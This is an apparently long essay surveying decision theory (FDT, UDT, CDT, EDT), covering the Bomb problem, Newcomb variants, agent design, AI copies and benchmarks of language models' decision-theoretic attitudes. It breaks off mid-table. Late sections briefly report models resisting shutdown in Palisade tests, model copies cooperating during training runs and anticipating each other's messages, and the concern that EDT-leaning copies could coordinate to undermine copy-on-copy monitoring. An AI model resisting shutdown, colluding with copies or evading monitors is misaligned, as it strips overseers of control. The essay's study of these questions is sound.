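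Some of the horror of Bomb comes from the stakes. A reader of MacAskill's essay compares it to a button that pays $100 and carries the same tiny risk of burning to death. Most people would refuse to press it, although they run much larger risks whenever they cross a road. The reader suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the policy of taking Left costs an average of $10 and the policy of taking Right costs $99. But an agent that sees the fine in the box still loses $900 more by taking Left. The policy and the individual choice therefore still conflict without the bomb, and it is easier to imagine a sensible person taking either side.

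### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility. Such an agent doesn't need expected utility, because no probabilities remain for the theories to disagree about. MacAskill expects the reply that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. He answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to its evidence, and that a similar principle about near-certainty would support his objection just as well.

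In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that an agent has nothing left to gain from such a policy by the time it acts on it. He imagines everyone in the world falling into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes only the people it expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later for no benefit. FDT requires a person who has been awake for thirty years to cut off the leg, since people with that disposition are much more likely to wake. But the probability that this person is awake is already 100%. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the disposition was worth having but denies that this makes the act rational.

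EDT and CDT agents both obey Guaranteed Payoffs, so the principle doesn't favour either. It does exclude every theory that tells an agent to leave $1,000 beside a visibly full box. It also forbids the traveller in Parfit's story to pay a driver who never misjudges anyone, because once in the city, the traveller is certain that paying will cost him $1,000 and bring him nothing. Several readers of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* treat the traveller as a counterexample to the principle. Another reader mentions nuclear deterrence, which depends on a country's willingness to retaliate when retaliation can no longer help it.

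One commenter worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT. He objects that Guaranteed Payoffs stops an agent from accepting a loss in one chance outcome in order to gain in another. In his example, a good predictor offers to bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against the agent's $1. Nobody enforces the bet. If the agent wins, the predictor pays only if it thinks the agent would have paid after losing. An agent that pays its losses gains an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per toss. An agent that obeys Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay after losing, because it would get nothing in return. The predictor therefore never pays it after a win, and the agent averages zero.

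A defender of the principle can answer that the agent should sign a contract before the toss. But this helps only agents who can bind themselves, and Meacham's reply to the evidentialists also applies here, that good results with a contract don't make up for bad advice to an agent without one. The two sides disagree about whether "don't pay" is bad advice after a lost toss.

### When the starting point doesn't matter

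Statisticians have long chosen rules for responding to data before seeing the data, and the chosen rule usually still selects the best act once the data arrive. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives a short proof that explains why. Suppose a rule has the highest expected payoff under some prior, but for certain data with positive probability it selects a worse act than another available one. Substituting the better act for those data, and leaving the rest of the rule unchanged, would produce a rule with a higher expected payoff. This contradicts the assumption that the original rule was the best.

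The proof relies on the swap leaving everything else as it was. In general, a policy's expected utility is

V(policy) = Σ P(e | policy) × V(act chosen after e),

where *e* runs over what the agent might observe. In ordinary problems P(e | policy) is the same for every policy, so the agent can improve each term separately. In Bomb, the probability of seeing the bomb is 10⁻²⁴ for an agent that would take Left and almost 1 for an agent that would take Right. Replacing "Left" with "Right" improves the response to the bomb, but it also makes the bomb nearly certain.

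MacAskill objects with the example of a person who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but turned out to prefer hummus. This is an ordinary problem, in which nobody arranges the tasting according to what the person would order afterwards. As Demski points out, choosing the best policy and updating on the evidence therefore recommend the same choice here, but not in Bomb or in problems with transparent boxes. So the example gives no reason to reject scoring by the prior, but it also doesn't support using it where the two methods differ.

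For those cases, Demski argues that the probabilities in MacAskill's own description favour Left. The description includes the predictor's error rate, so it allows for outcomes other than the one the agent is looking at. By those odds, someone who takes Left does better a trillion trillion times for each time they do worse. Demski compares someone who takes Left and complains on seeing the bomb to a gambler who took a superb bet, lost, and now calls the bet foolish. The MIRI commenter makes the same point using people who boarded a plane that later crashed.

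Both comparisons leave out that the agent in Bomb can still take a safe box, whereas the gambler has already lost and the passengers can't get off the plane. If the passengers could buy parachutes for $100 as the plane fell, no one would refuse one because the decision to fly had been a good one. Demski can reply that Bomb is like a flight that sells cheap tickets only to people who would refuse the parachute. That is true, and it explains why someone would want to be such a person, but critics of FDT already grant this.

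Game theorists call a strategy subgame-optimal if it is the best one from every point in the game tree onwards, including points that the strategy makes very unlikely. Taking Left is not subgame-optimal, because it is terrible in the branch with the bomb even though it is best for the whole tree. Demski describes UDT, for single-player games, as what you get when you drop the requirement of subgame-optimality.

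### Demski's condition on problems

Demski requires every problem to come with a construction, which is a procedure for putting agents into the problem. This requirement can serve as a third fairness condition, alongside equal opportunity and dependence on behaviour alone. A problem is then a fair test only if its description includes the construction and the tester scores agents on the whole construction.

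Bomb is hard to stage under this condition. A tester would need about 10²⁴ runs to find one FDT agent with a bomb in front of it, which would take some 32 billion years at a million runs a second. If the predictor never erred, the condition would exclude the problem entirely for agents that take Left, because they would never see a bomb.

Some people outside the FDT camp also want more detail. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange about an earlier FDT paper, one participant agrees that problems with predictors need fuller specification. He guesses that game theorists would then get the right answer by their standard methods. He thinks people go wrong by failing to formalise problems that contain very good predictors, not by following the wrong decision theory.

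As a test of fairness, though, the condition is weak, because a rigged problem can still be fully specified. For example, a predictor might pay only followers of CDT, or reward agents that choose alphabetically. Demski excludes such problems by using only game trees, which cannot include a rule about how the agent thinks.

Constructing a test problem also doesn't settle whether to judge agents before or after they see the evidence. A tester could run the full procedure, discard every run in which no bomb appears, and compare the remaining agents. The FDT agents among them would burn to death, and the others would lose $100. Demski would count the discarded runs, but MacAskill would not.

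### What the simulated agent sees

Asking for detail matters more for a question that Wei Dai, who originated UDT, raises in his comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. MacAskill says the predictor ran a simulation but doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw in the Left box.

Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty box. It took Left, as anyone would, so the predictor normally leaves the bomb out. A real agent sees a bomb only when the predictor makes its one-in-a-trillion-trillion error, and the agent's response to bombs had no influence on the prediction. Judged by the prior, the best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb, at an average cost of 10⁻²² dollars. UDT therefore agrees with CDT and EDT, and the case is no longer a counterexample.

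Now suppose the simulation saw a bomb. An agent looking at a bomb can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. Dai thinks a selfish agent might reason that if it is the simulation, it will vanish whatever it chooses, and if it is real, taking Left will kill it, so it should take Right. UDT can't reproduce this reasoning because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in a history is "me". An agent using UDT therefore cares about its copies as much as itself. Dai considers this a real problem for a theory of how humans should choose, since humans plausibly have such selfish values. He thinks it is less of a problem for AI systems, because he sees no sense in giving them these values.

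Another reader answered that even a selfish person would want to commit, before opening her eyes, to taking Left. Dai agreed, but pointed out that she could say she had made no such commitment, and he was not sure how to answer that.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT using the same uncertainty. MacAskill wrote that the FDT agent takes Left knowing that it will burn. The post argues that the agent doesn't know this, because it may be the simulation, in which case taking Left leads to an empty box and saves $100. The post compares the agent to a person who wakes in one of two identical rooms, chosen by a fair coin. A box in the room holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. Asking the person what to do "if it landed tails" would be pointless, because they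 can't tell how it landed.

The argument that the agent might be a simulation works only if the predictor creates something with the agent's point of view. Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows it is real. A commenter on the 2025 post supposes instead that the predictor studied the agent's brain and deduced what the agent would do. FDT still seems to recommend Left in that version, even though there is no simulation the agent could be. If that advice is right, the reason can't be that the agent is unsure whether it is real.

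The note can also make the problem inconsistent. If the predictor always leaves a note truthfully stating her prediction, an agent can make a rule of doing the opposite, and she will be wrong about it every time. As another commenter shows, always leaving such a note is incompatible with her error rate, unless some agents can't follow that rule. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post, gives a consistent version. The predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing the note. If it would take Right, she leaves both the note and the bomb, and otherwise she leaves neither. The post calls her a counterfactual predictor because the agent may never see the note.

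Bomb then resembles ransomware, a variant of the blackmail case. An extortionist encrypts a company's files and demands $100 for them, but only after predicting that the company will pay, because a failed attack leaves the extortionist worse off. According to the post, a refuser loses after a rare misprediction, but the policy of refusing wins almost everywhere else. Its author writes, "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and doubts that the word "rational" settles who is correct.

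The comparison makes FDT's advice look more familiar, but it also gives the other party a motive. The extortionist attacks for money, and many people approve of refusing because it makes extortion less profitable, whereas MacAskill's predictor is dead and wanted nothing. Someone who would refuse the ransom but pay for the Right box may be responding to that difference, so they are not necessarily inconsistent.

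### The commitment proposal

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (July 2026) suggests a way out of the impasse, which is for defenders of FDT and UDT to call their view "commitment theory" instead of a decision theory. Everyone agrees that a person who expects a blackmailer with good foresight should bind themselves not to pay, if they can. Schmied generalises this into a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who has made it pays the driver in the city and takes Left in Bomb. They only have to accept that making the commitment was rational, not that either act is rational at the time.

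Academic philosophers have a similar debate about resoluteness, which means carrying out a plan that conflicts with one's present preferences. Andreou examines arguments that a rational agent can be resolute in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Some of these arguments evaluate ways of deliberating separately from acts, and defend acting on a beneficial way of deliberating even against one's preferences.

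Commenting on the version on Schmied's own blog, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposes a compromise close to MacAskill's distinction between judging acts and judging decision procedures. In his view, CDT identifies the rational act and FDT the rational algorithm, and Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm doesn't always output the rational act. Yudkowsky rejects this compromise, replying that an FDT agent takes its algorithm as given and determines what that algorithm outputs, rather than comparing algorithms it might have run.

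Yudkowsky also denies that the great commitment would turn a CDT agent into an FDT agent. A CDT agent commits itself only because of what the commitment can cause, so it has no reason to include predictions already made. Schmied answers that this hardly matters for humans, since nobody has predicted our earlier selves in enough detail. That seems right about daily life, but not about Bomb. If the predictor ran her simulation before the agent made the commitment, the commitment came too late to keep the bomb out of the box, and a causalist has no reason to make it cover her prediction. Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but for a causalist this is true only for predictions made after the commitment.

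Dai objects that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too early. He would first want to rule out a more elegant account, on which people should always do what is rational and never have to force themselves to be irrational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets. He also doesn't think his reframing is the whole truth. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, his summary of the series, he writes that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which he then defends.

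One such commitment concerns whether the agents who never see a bomb exist. If they all do, perhaps in other branches of a very large universe, then the policy of taking Left saves 10²⁴ of them $100 each and causes one death, and the average over the prior describes a real population. If only the agent in front of the bomb exists, nobody saves that money. Scoring by the prior doesn't require the other agents to be real, but it is easier to see why the agent should care about the average if they are.

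### Whether either starting point is neutral

Guaranteed Payoffs assumes that an agent should compare only what its acts would bring about in the state it knows it is in, though the principle looks neutral because it involves no formula for expected utility. A follower of UDT rejects this assumption whenever the response to a state affects how often the state arises. Using the principle against FDT therefore begs the question, as does using scores based on the prior against MacAskill, who has no reason to judge an act by outcomes he knows did not happen.

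Demski's argument for judging an agent from its prior extends Yudkowsky's charge that CDT is reflectively inconsistent. EDT and CDT agents choosing a procedure for problems they have yet to face would often choose FDT, while an FDT agent would keep its own theory. This is the best argument for judging an agent before it sees the evidence, but the EDT and CDT agents' approval of FDT doesn't last. If a CDT agent adopted FDT's policy for Bomb but was guided by CDT again when it saw the bomb, it would give almost anything to be rid of the policy. Siding with the agent's earlier judgement requires already believing that it has authority over the later one.

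Being horrified at the thought of taking Left can't settle the question either. *How to not do decision theory backwards* warns against treating strong intuitions about particular cases as data that a theory must fit, and recommends weighing the reasons for each act. In Bomb, the only reason to take Left is that a predictor would have foreseen that choice and not put the bomb in the box. The theories disagree about whether this is still a reason when the bomb is in the box.

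So a tester can't defend either starting point without assuming part of a decision theory. The tester can avoid the choice by using only problems in which the chance of each observation is the same whatever the agent would do in response. Newcomb's original problem and the smoking lesion meet this condition. It rules out the transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker, which are FDT's best cases, and Bomb, the standard case against FDT. It also rules out the Newcomb Coin Toss, where the light depends on a forecast of how the agent will respond to it. A tester who wants to keep any of the excluded problems has to report two scores for it, one judging the agent before it sees the evidence and one judging it after.

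## Which problems a designer should prepare an agent for

A designer can avoid part of this dispute because she needs to know which agent will do well, not which act is rational. A causal decision theorist can think it is wrong to leave $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem and still have good reason to build an agent that does so. The right design depends on the problems the agent will face, so the designer also has to ask how often problems like Newcomb's occur outside philosophy.

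### Building the agent before or after the prediction

Suppose a designer who follows CDT is building an agent to earn money for her. Next week, a predictor with 99% accuracy will examine the finished agent and fill Newcomb's boxes. Her choice of design comes before the examination, so it can affect what goes into the opaque box. By the ordinary causal calculation, a one-boxing agent is worth $990,000 to her and a two-boxing agent $11,000. She builds the one-boxer, for the same reason Yudkowsky's CDT agent rewrites its own code.

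Now suppose the predictor studied the designer a year ago, forecast what she would build, and filled the boxes accordingly. What she builds now can't change the probability *p* that the opaque box is full, so she expects a one-boxer to earn her *p* × $1,000,000 and a two-boxer to earn her $1,000 more. She therefore builds the two-boxer, however good the predictor's record is. A CDT agent is in the same position if the prediction was made before the agent existed, and as Meacham noted, even the ability to bind itself to a choice would not help it.

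If the agent can find out when the predictor did its work, the designer should build one that takes a single box after a recent examination and both boxes after an old forecast. Otherwise she has to settle on one answer for both cases. Let *f* be the probability that the prediction comes after she has built the agent. The one-boxer's advantage is then

f × $979,000 − (1 − f) × $1,000,

which is positive if *f* is more than about 0.1%. Even a designer who thinks that almost all predictors finished their work long ago should build a one-boxer.

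Designers who follow CDT, EDT or FDT agree about how to prepare an agent for predictions made after they choose what to build, but they may disagree about predictions made before that choice. An EDT designer treats building a one-boxer as good evidence that the box is full, and an FDT designer will build one if the forecaster modelled her reasoning about what to build. A designer therefore still needs a decision theory of her own, but only for these earlier predictions. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and in Parfit's desert, all three designers would build an agent that leaves the $1,000 or pays the driver, as long as they act before anyone makes a prediction.

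This is consistent with Greene's view that a prediction made before the agent existed tests an "agent generator." The generator may include a company as well as a designer. A company can still cause the box to be full if it adopts a rule of building only one-boxers before any predictor has studied the company.

### Would a theory choose itself?

In 1982, the philosopher Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision problem. He called the series of problems an agent will face its "world", and the choice of a theory for handling them the "world decision problem". In some worlds, a theory recommends adopting one of its rivals. Skyrms called a theory self-recommending in the worlds where it recommends itself.

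Meacham defines a comprehensive strategy as one that assigns an act to every combination of probabilities, utilities and available acts. A theory is self-recommending, from the viewpoint of an agent with certain probabilities and utilities, if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest.

Meacham restricts the test, because a theory can fail it for reasons unrelated to the theory itself. For example, an agent that knows a coin landed heads, but expects to forget this before betting on it, would like its later self to bet on heads whatever it then believes. He therefore considers only agents that expect to update on their evidence in the standard way, keep the same utilities and almost always follow the theory. EDT and CDT still fail. In the transparent Newcomb problem, EDT ranks the strategy of leaving the $1,000 above the strategy its followers carry out. CDT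 ranks accepting only the first 100 pieces of Eve's apple above accepting them all.

This test is attractive because it judges each theory by its own standard, so nobody has to defend an outside one. But a designer still has to choose the problems. CDT recommends itself to an agent that is sure it will never meet a predictor or an infinite series of offers, and anyone who demands that a theory recommend itself in *every* world has to say which worlds count. Meacham's definition also includes much of the behaviour-only condition. It ranks patterns of acts, so a demon who pays people simply for not following a theory does not make that theory fail, at least on a causal reading.

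Passing the self-recommendation test doesn't prove much either. A rule that ranks both acts and strategies alphabetically can recommend itself. Meacham calls self-recommendation a nice feature, and his own theory has it, since agents who follow it do whatever they would have bound themselves to do. But he notes a drawback, using the example of an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar and expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so Meacham's theory recommends going, while EDT sensibly recommends staying home. A designer whose agent will sometimes depart from its strategy should worry about this, because a plan that is best when followed perfectly may be a bad one for that agent.

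### Choosing for a particular environment

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants that FDT may be the better choice for an engineer who wants a purely selfish agent to do well over its lifetime in a world like ours. But he thinks this depends on the environment. If somebody offers FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents very good ones, the engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill similarly holds that what to code into an AI depends on messy facts about the world.

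Defenders of FDT say a world that punishes FDT's followers is unfair. That is a good reason not to blame the theory for the results, but it doesn't help an engineer whose agent has to operate in that world. How much a problem matters to her depends on how likely her agent is to face it, not on whether it is fair.

Greene wants decision theorists to test theories as scientists do, and he wants something more general than advice for one environment. He borrows a motivating example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and players who choose at random win half the time. Real players do much better because a large majority say "heads". Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is rational, whatever its rationale.

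Greene's tests require that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time and ability to calculate, and that the rewards not refer to the theory an agent follows. He says a demon who kills CDT agents is no evidence against CDT, just as someone who poisons every patient given a flu treatment is no evidence against the treatment. He drops the condition about calculation when he turns to agents with limited abilities. For these agents, a tester would specify a set of problems, a level of ability and a time limit, and prefer the theory with the best weighted average.

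He also applies the approach to Gibbard and Harper's story of a man who must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there. For a CDT agent, leaning towards one city is a reason to prefer the other. In Meacham's version, the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour from each, with five hours until jackals come out. He turns back whenever his steps make him expect Death ahead, and he wastes four hours in the desert. If the agent can instead pay $1 to base the choice on a coin that Death can't predict, half of those who pay survive, while almost everyone who doesn't pay dies. A theory that does well when judged by results recommends paying, but Greene finds it less clear that paying itself has good effects, because the man might have gone to the same city without the coin and kept his dollar.

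Greene suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate test. On his view, a rational act is one recommended by a theory that does best in the tests under consideration. This is a reasonable answer for a designer who has a list of likely problems, but she must decide on other grounds which problems to list and how much weight to give each.

Schwarz suggests that the designer could also keep CDT and change what the agent wants. In one example, Twinky and her clone are under arrest. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. If Twinky cares about the clone's years as much as her own, she compares their total years in prison. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses,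 the total is ten either way, so silence is never worse. If she expects the clone to stay silent, she will do the same as long as she gives the clone's years more than one-ninth the weight of her own. Similarly, an agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who can foresee this will mostly leave it alone.

Schwarz's design has side effects that an FDT agent would avoid. Perrault and Wilder (2026) note in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that an agent that cares about its group for its own sake should go on helping a copy even when the copy's reward is opposed to its own. The altered CDT agent also still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz accepts this because he thinks such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

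### Could anyone stage Newcomb's problem?

Other philosophers are just as doubtful. Ahmed defends one-boxing, but he wrote in 2014 that the problem is science fiction and that nobody has ever faced it or ever will. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies everything the usual description seems to require. José Luis Bermúdez examined the proposed real-life examples in 2018 and found none of them genuine. He challenged anyone who thinks the problem tells against EDT to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could arrive at the necessary probabilities.

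Neal responds to this challenge with a predictor of modest accuracy. It sorts people into categories by ordinary facts such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then predicts each person's choice from how often people in the same category take one box. This works because different groups of people differ on average in almost everything.

In one of his numerical examples, 80% of people are in a group where 5% take one box, and 20% are in a group where 55% do. If the predictor simply guesses the commoner choice in each group, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Neal wants it to be equally accurate for both. It can achieve this by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, which makes it right 77% of the time. The average winnings are then roughly:

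| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Two-boxers do better than one-boxers within each group but far worse overall, which is Simpson's paradox again. Under both EDT and CDT, anyone who knows their group and the predictor's method should take both boxes. The theories therefore conflict only for people who don't know how the predictor has classified them, and Neal's predictor has to keep some of its method secret.

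The predictor also has to learn how often people in each group take one box. People's answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, so Neal imagines a rich and unscrupulous predictor that deceives its early participants. It tells them that it has a certain accuracy, perhaps bribes others to vouch for this, and records what they do. If it can't achieve the advertised accuracy from these records, it tries again with a lower figure. Once the advertised accuracy matches what it can achieve, it can tell later participants the truth.

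There is some evidence that a program could predict people's choices in a Newcomb problem from their earlier answers. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported falsely telling 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices in a small Newcomb problem this way. About 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky then found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices from the earlier answers. That figure is probably too high, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people, but EDT and CDT conflict even at a far lower accuracy. The stakes were only about a dollar, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people would do for a million.

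Neal defends taking both boxes in these cases with what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor makes one prediction for a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto. It fills everyone's opaque box if most of them are one-boxers and no one's otherwise. Suppose the participants know that the majority is 80% but not which way it goes. Someone who considers herself a typical Torontonian will treat her own choice as evidence of the majority's, so EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But either everyone gets the million or no one does, so the two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer than the one-boxers.

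Neal then moves to the ordinary problem. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in things like religion, reading and diet, any of which might affect both their choices and the predictor's forecasts. Neal thinks a participant who knew exactly how these influences worked should clearly take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible set of influences, he concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know which set is real. Ahmed rejects this kind of step, arguing that learning the causes changes what an act is evidence for, so the participant faces a different problem once she knows them. An evidentialist can add that over many cities, half with each kind of majority, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Neal's example makes two-boxing more appealing, but it doesn't give an evidentialist a new reason to think that comparisons within one city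 are the right ones.

FDT probably recommends the same choice as CDT here, as it does when a predictor knows only whether someone is Scottish or English. The exception is when many of the people the statistics describe reason as the FDT agent does, because the statistics then depend partly on the agent's own decision procedure. So the version of Newcomb's problem that is easiest to stage distinguishes EDT from CDT but may not distinguish FDT from CDT.

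Neal thinks some variants are infeasible. In Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, the participant chooses boxes and then bets on whether the predictor was right. A CDT agent that leans towards one box expects to find it full, so it prefers to take both and bet against the predictor. Once it leans that way, it has reason to switch back. Neal argues that the agent would keep changing its mind until time ran out, so its choice would be close to random, and no predictor that relied on categories could reach the 75% accuracy the problem requires.

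### Prediction by simulation

Intuitions in favour of taking one box are strongest when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal thinks a predictor can't be that accurate by sorting people into categories, because a person's choice may depend on whether she recalls a certain memory or her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. To be right 99.99% of the time, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether a good enough one is possible.

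If it is, the participant may herself be a conscious simulation, which is why Neal thinks that CDT recommends one-boxing. If she is the original, taking one box loses $1,000. If she is the simulation, it puts $1,000,000 in the original's box. With equal chances, one-boxing is better by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Neal concludes that CDT is right in both kinds of case, taking both boxes from a moderately good predictor and one box from a nearly perfect one. The one-box answer depends on the predictor's simulation of the participant wanting the original to be rich. Neal considers it bizarre for the simulation not to want this, since the two have almost identical thoughts and neither knows which it is. But if the simulation cared only about its own fate, its choice would make no difference to it, so the participant should decide as though she were the original, and CDT would take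 both boxes.

He also calculates the payoffs when the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority. Taking one box with a probability of about 99.98% then earns 8 cents more on average than always taking one box. The gain is trivial, but it arises because the original and the simulations can choose differently, so a participant shouldn't treat them as one person who must always make the same choice.

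### AI agents and their copies

Most of the obstacles to near-perfect prediction disappear if the participant is a program, because digital computers are designed so that anyone with access can copy a program's exact state. Neal points out that a predictor could run the copy in the same artificial surroundings on a faster computer and know the choice before the original starts to deliberate. Live video from the outside world would prevent this, because the original would see something the copy hadn't. Neal thinks the right choice for an AI may differ from the right choice for a human, but he doesn't conclude that an AI should take one box. He thinks settling the question may require knowing whether two identical runs are two conscious beings or one.

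His causal argument for one-boxing also requires each copy to care about what the other gets. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that an agent's goals may be indexical, meaning that each copy cares only about its own success. Such a copy has no reason to earn money for the original. If both copies want one particular bank account to be as large as possible, the argument works and a CDT agent takes one box. Copies that want exactly the same outcome also don't face a prisoner's dilemma when they meet, because neither gains anything by betraying the other. Palisade Research tested whether AI models would prevent their own shutdown, and in some tests told the model that the computer held its only copy. *How to Count AIs* takes the results to suggest that at least some models' self-interest extends to their copies.

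Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, write that AI agents in strategic interactions commonly run on the same family of language models, partly because users choose from a few highly capable ones. They conclude that nobody should assume such agents decide independently. But they think an agent will rarely meet its exact copy, which would need the same underlying model, numerical compression, surrounding software and instructions.

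Kundu and colleagues model imperfect copies with a number *b* between 0 and 1, the probability that if one agent changed its choice, the other would change in the same way. At 0, the agents reason as in ordinary game theory, and at 1, as exact copies would under EDT. With Twinky's prison sentences, an agent that expects both to confess would serve five years. If it switches to silence, it expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 10 years, which is less than five if *b* is above 56%. If both plan to stay silent, a *b* of at least 20% is enough to keep them from switching to confession. Copies therefore don't have to be very close for their similarity to matter, at least in pairs. Kundu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far agents who reason this way can fall short of the best outcome they could reach by all acting alike. The limit is a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the payoff range, where *n* is the number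 of agents. When *b* is 95%, it is 5% for two agents and 37% for ten.

The difficulty is finding *b*. Two agents may agree on 95% of test questions because both know the answers, which is little evidence that they would change their minds together in a dilemma. Neal's treatment of a human prisoner's dilemma shows how weak the link between two players' choices can be. Alice gains $1,000 by betraying her partner Sue, and Sue's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to Alice. Alice regards Sue as another member of a population whose habits she partly knows, so her own choice is one more observation of that population. If she already has the equivalent of 2*a* observations, evenly divided between cooperation and betrayal, her choice raises or lowers the probability that Sue cooperates by 1/(4*a* + 2). Under EDT, she should cooperate only if this shift is more than 0.0005, which means fewer than about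 a thousand earlier observations.

An AI agent with access to records of many thousands of runs of its own model could already know how likely a copy is to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If each copy picks its answer at random with those chances, the agent's own choice is no further evidence about what another copy will do, so EDT betrays the other copy, as CDT does. But if the copies compute the same answer from the same input, neither can cooperate unless the other does too, so EDT cooperates.

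FDT has a separate problem with near-copies. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing the algorithm of one version of Anthropic's model Claude would change the algorithm of the next version, and doubts that the question has an answer. FDT lacks a general method for finding such dependence, so its advice is least clear when agents that are similar but not identical meet, which is probably the most common kind of meeting among machines.

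Agents' behavior so far doesn't show which decision theory, if any, describes them. Perrault and Wilder describe incidents in which OpenAI's models cooperated during training runs, often in ways that lowered an individual agent's chance of completing its own task. The agents may have valued the group's success, or acted as if the success of similar agents served their own aims. Because they were largely duplicates, they may also have easily guessed where the others would look for messages, much as Schelling's players settle on "heads". Perrault and Wilder think the public evidence can't easily distinguish these explanations. They also find that describing a task differently can greatly change what current models do, so a designer can't assume that cooperation in one setting will carry over to another.

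All this shows that copying, similarity and prediction are ordinary for AI agents. It doesn't show how often they occur with payoffs that make the theories disagree, which a designer needs to know to decide how much weight to give each problem.

A designer has an influence that Neal's human participants lack. One Torontonian's choice hardly affects the statistics for Toronto, but a company that releases a million copies of an agent determines how agents of that kind behave. Suppose a predictor has never examined any individual copy and fills the box whenever most earlier copies took one box. A CDT agent that cares only about its own round takes both, because the record is already fixed. If every copy reasons this way, nearly all of them get $1,000. If the company had built one-boxers, nearly all of them would get $1,000,000. A company that follows CDT should therefore build one-boxers, because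 its choice of design causes the record, even though this predictor simulates nobody.

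## Benchmarks of decision theory for AI agents

A company that wants its agents to take one box has to find out whether they would. So far, developers have mostly done this by asking models questions. The best-known set comes from *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues. The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Oesterheld wrote most of them.

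### Skill and attitude

Of these questions, 407 test skill. A typical one describes a situation and asks what CDT would recommend, so a causalist and an evidentialist should give the same answer. Random guessing scores 40%. According to the benchmark paper, a perfect reasoner should score close to 100%, because a second expert checked every answer.

The other 130 questions test attitude, for instance by asking whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Decision theorists disagree about the answers, so Epoch AI leaves these questions out of a model's score and only records how often the model's answers match EDT's.

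The 2024 paper found that the models most likely to take one box were also better at the skill questions, a result recounted in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test of newer models. The models that favoured one box also did better on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. One possible explanation is that all models lean towards EDT equally, but weaker ones make more mistakes in working out what it recommends. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this by comparing questions about the same situation. After they allowed for how well a model understood that situation, its general skill still helped to predict its choice, so this explanation isn't enough.

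Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a single model with different safeguards, reports that skill and agreement with EDT still rise together in later models. Both also rise when a model gets more computing time for each question. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answers 98% of the skill questions correctly, so these questions are of little further use for assessing the best models.

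Anthropic gives practical reasons for measuring models' attitudes to decision theory. Models that favour EDT may cooperate better with each other without communicating. That would make it riskier to use one copy of a model to monitor another, but it could also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with these models. A high rate of agreement with EDT is therefore not in itself good or bad.

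### Towards EDT or towards FDT?

The trend may not really be towards EDT, because FDT gives the same answer to most of the attitude questions. Anthropic looked at what Mythos 5 wrote while answering them and found 102 transcripts in which it worked out what FDT, or a close relative such as UDT, would recommend. Its choices were:

| Mythos 5's own conclusion | Transcripts | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
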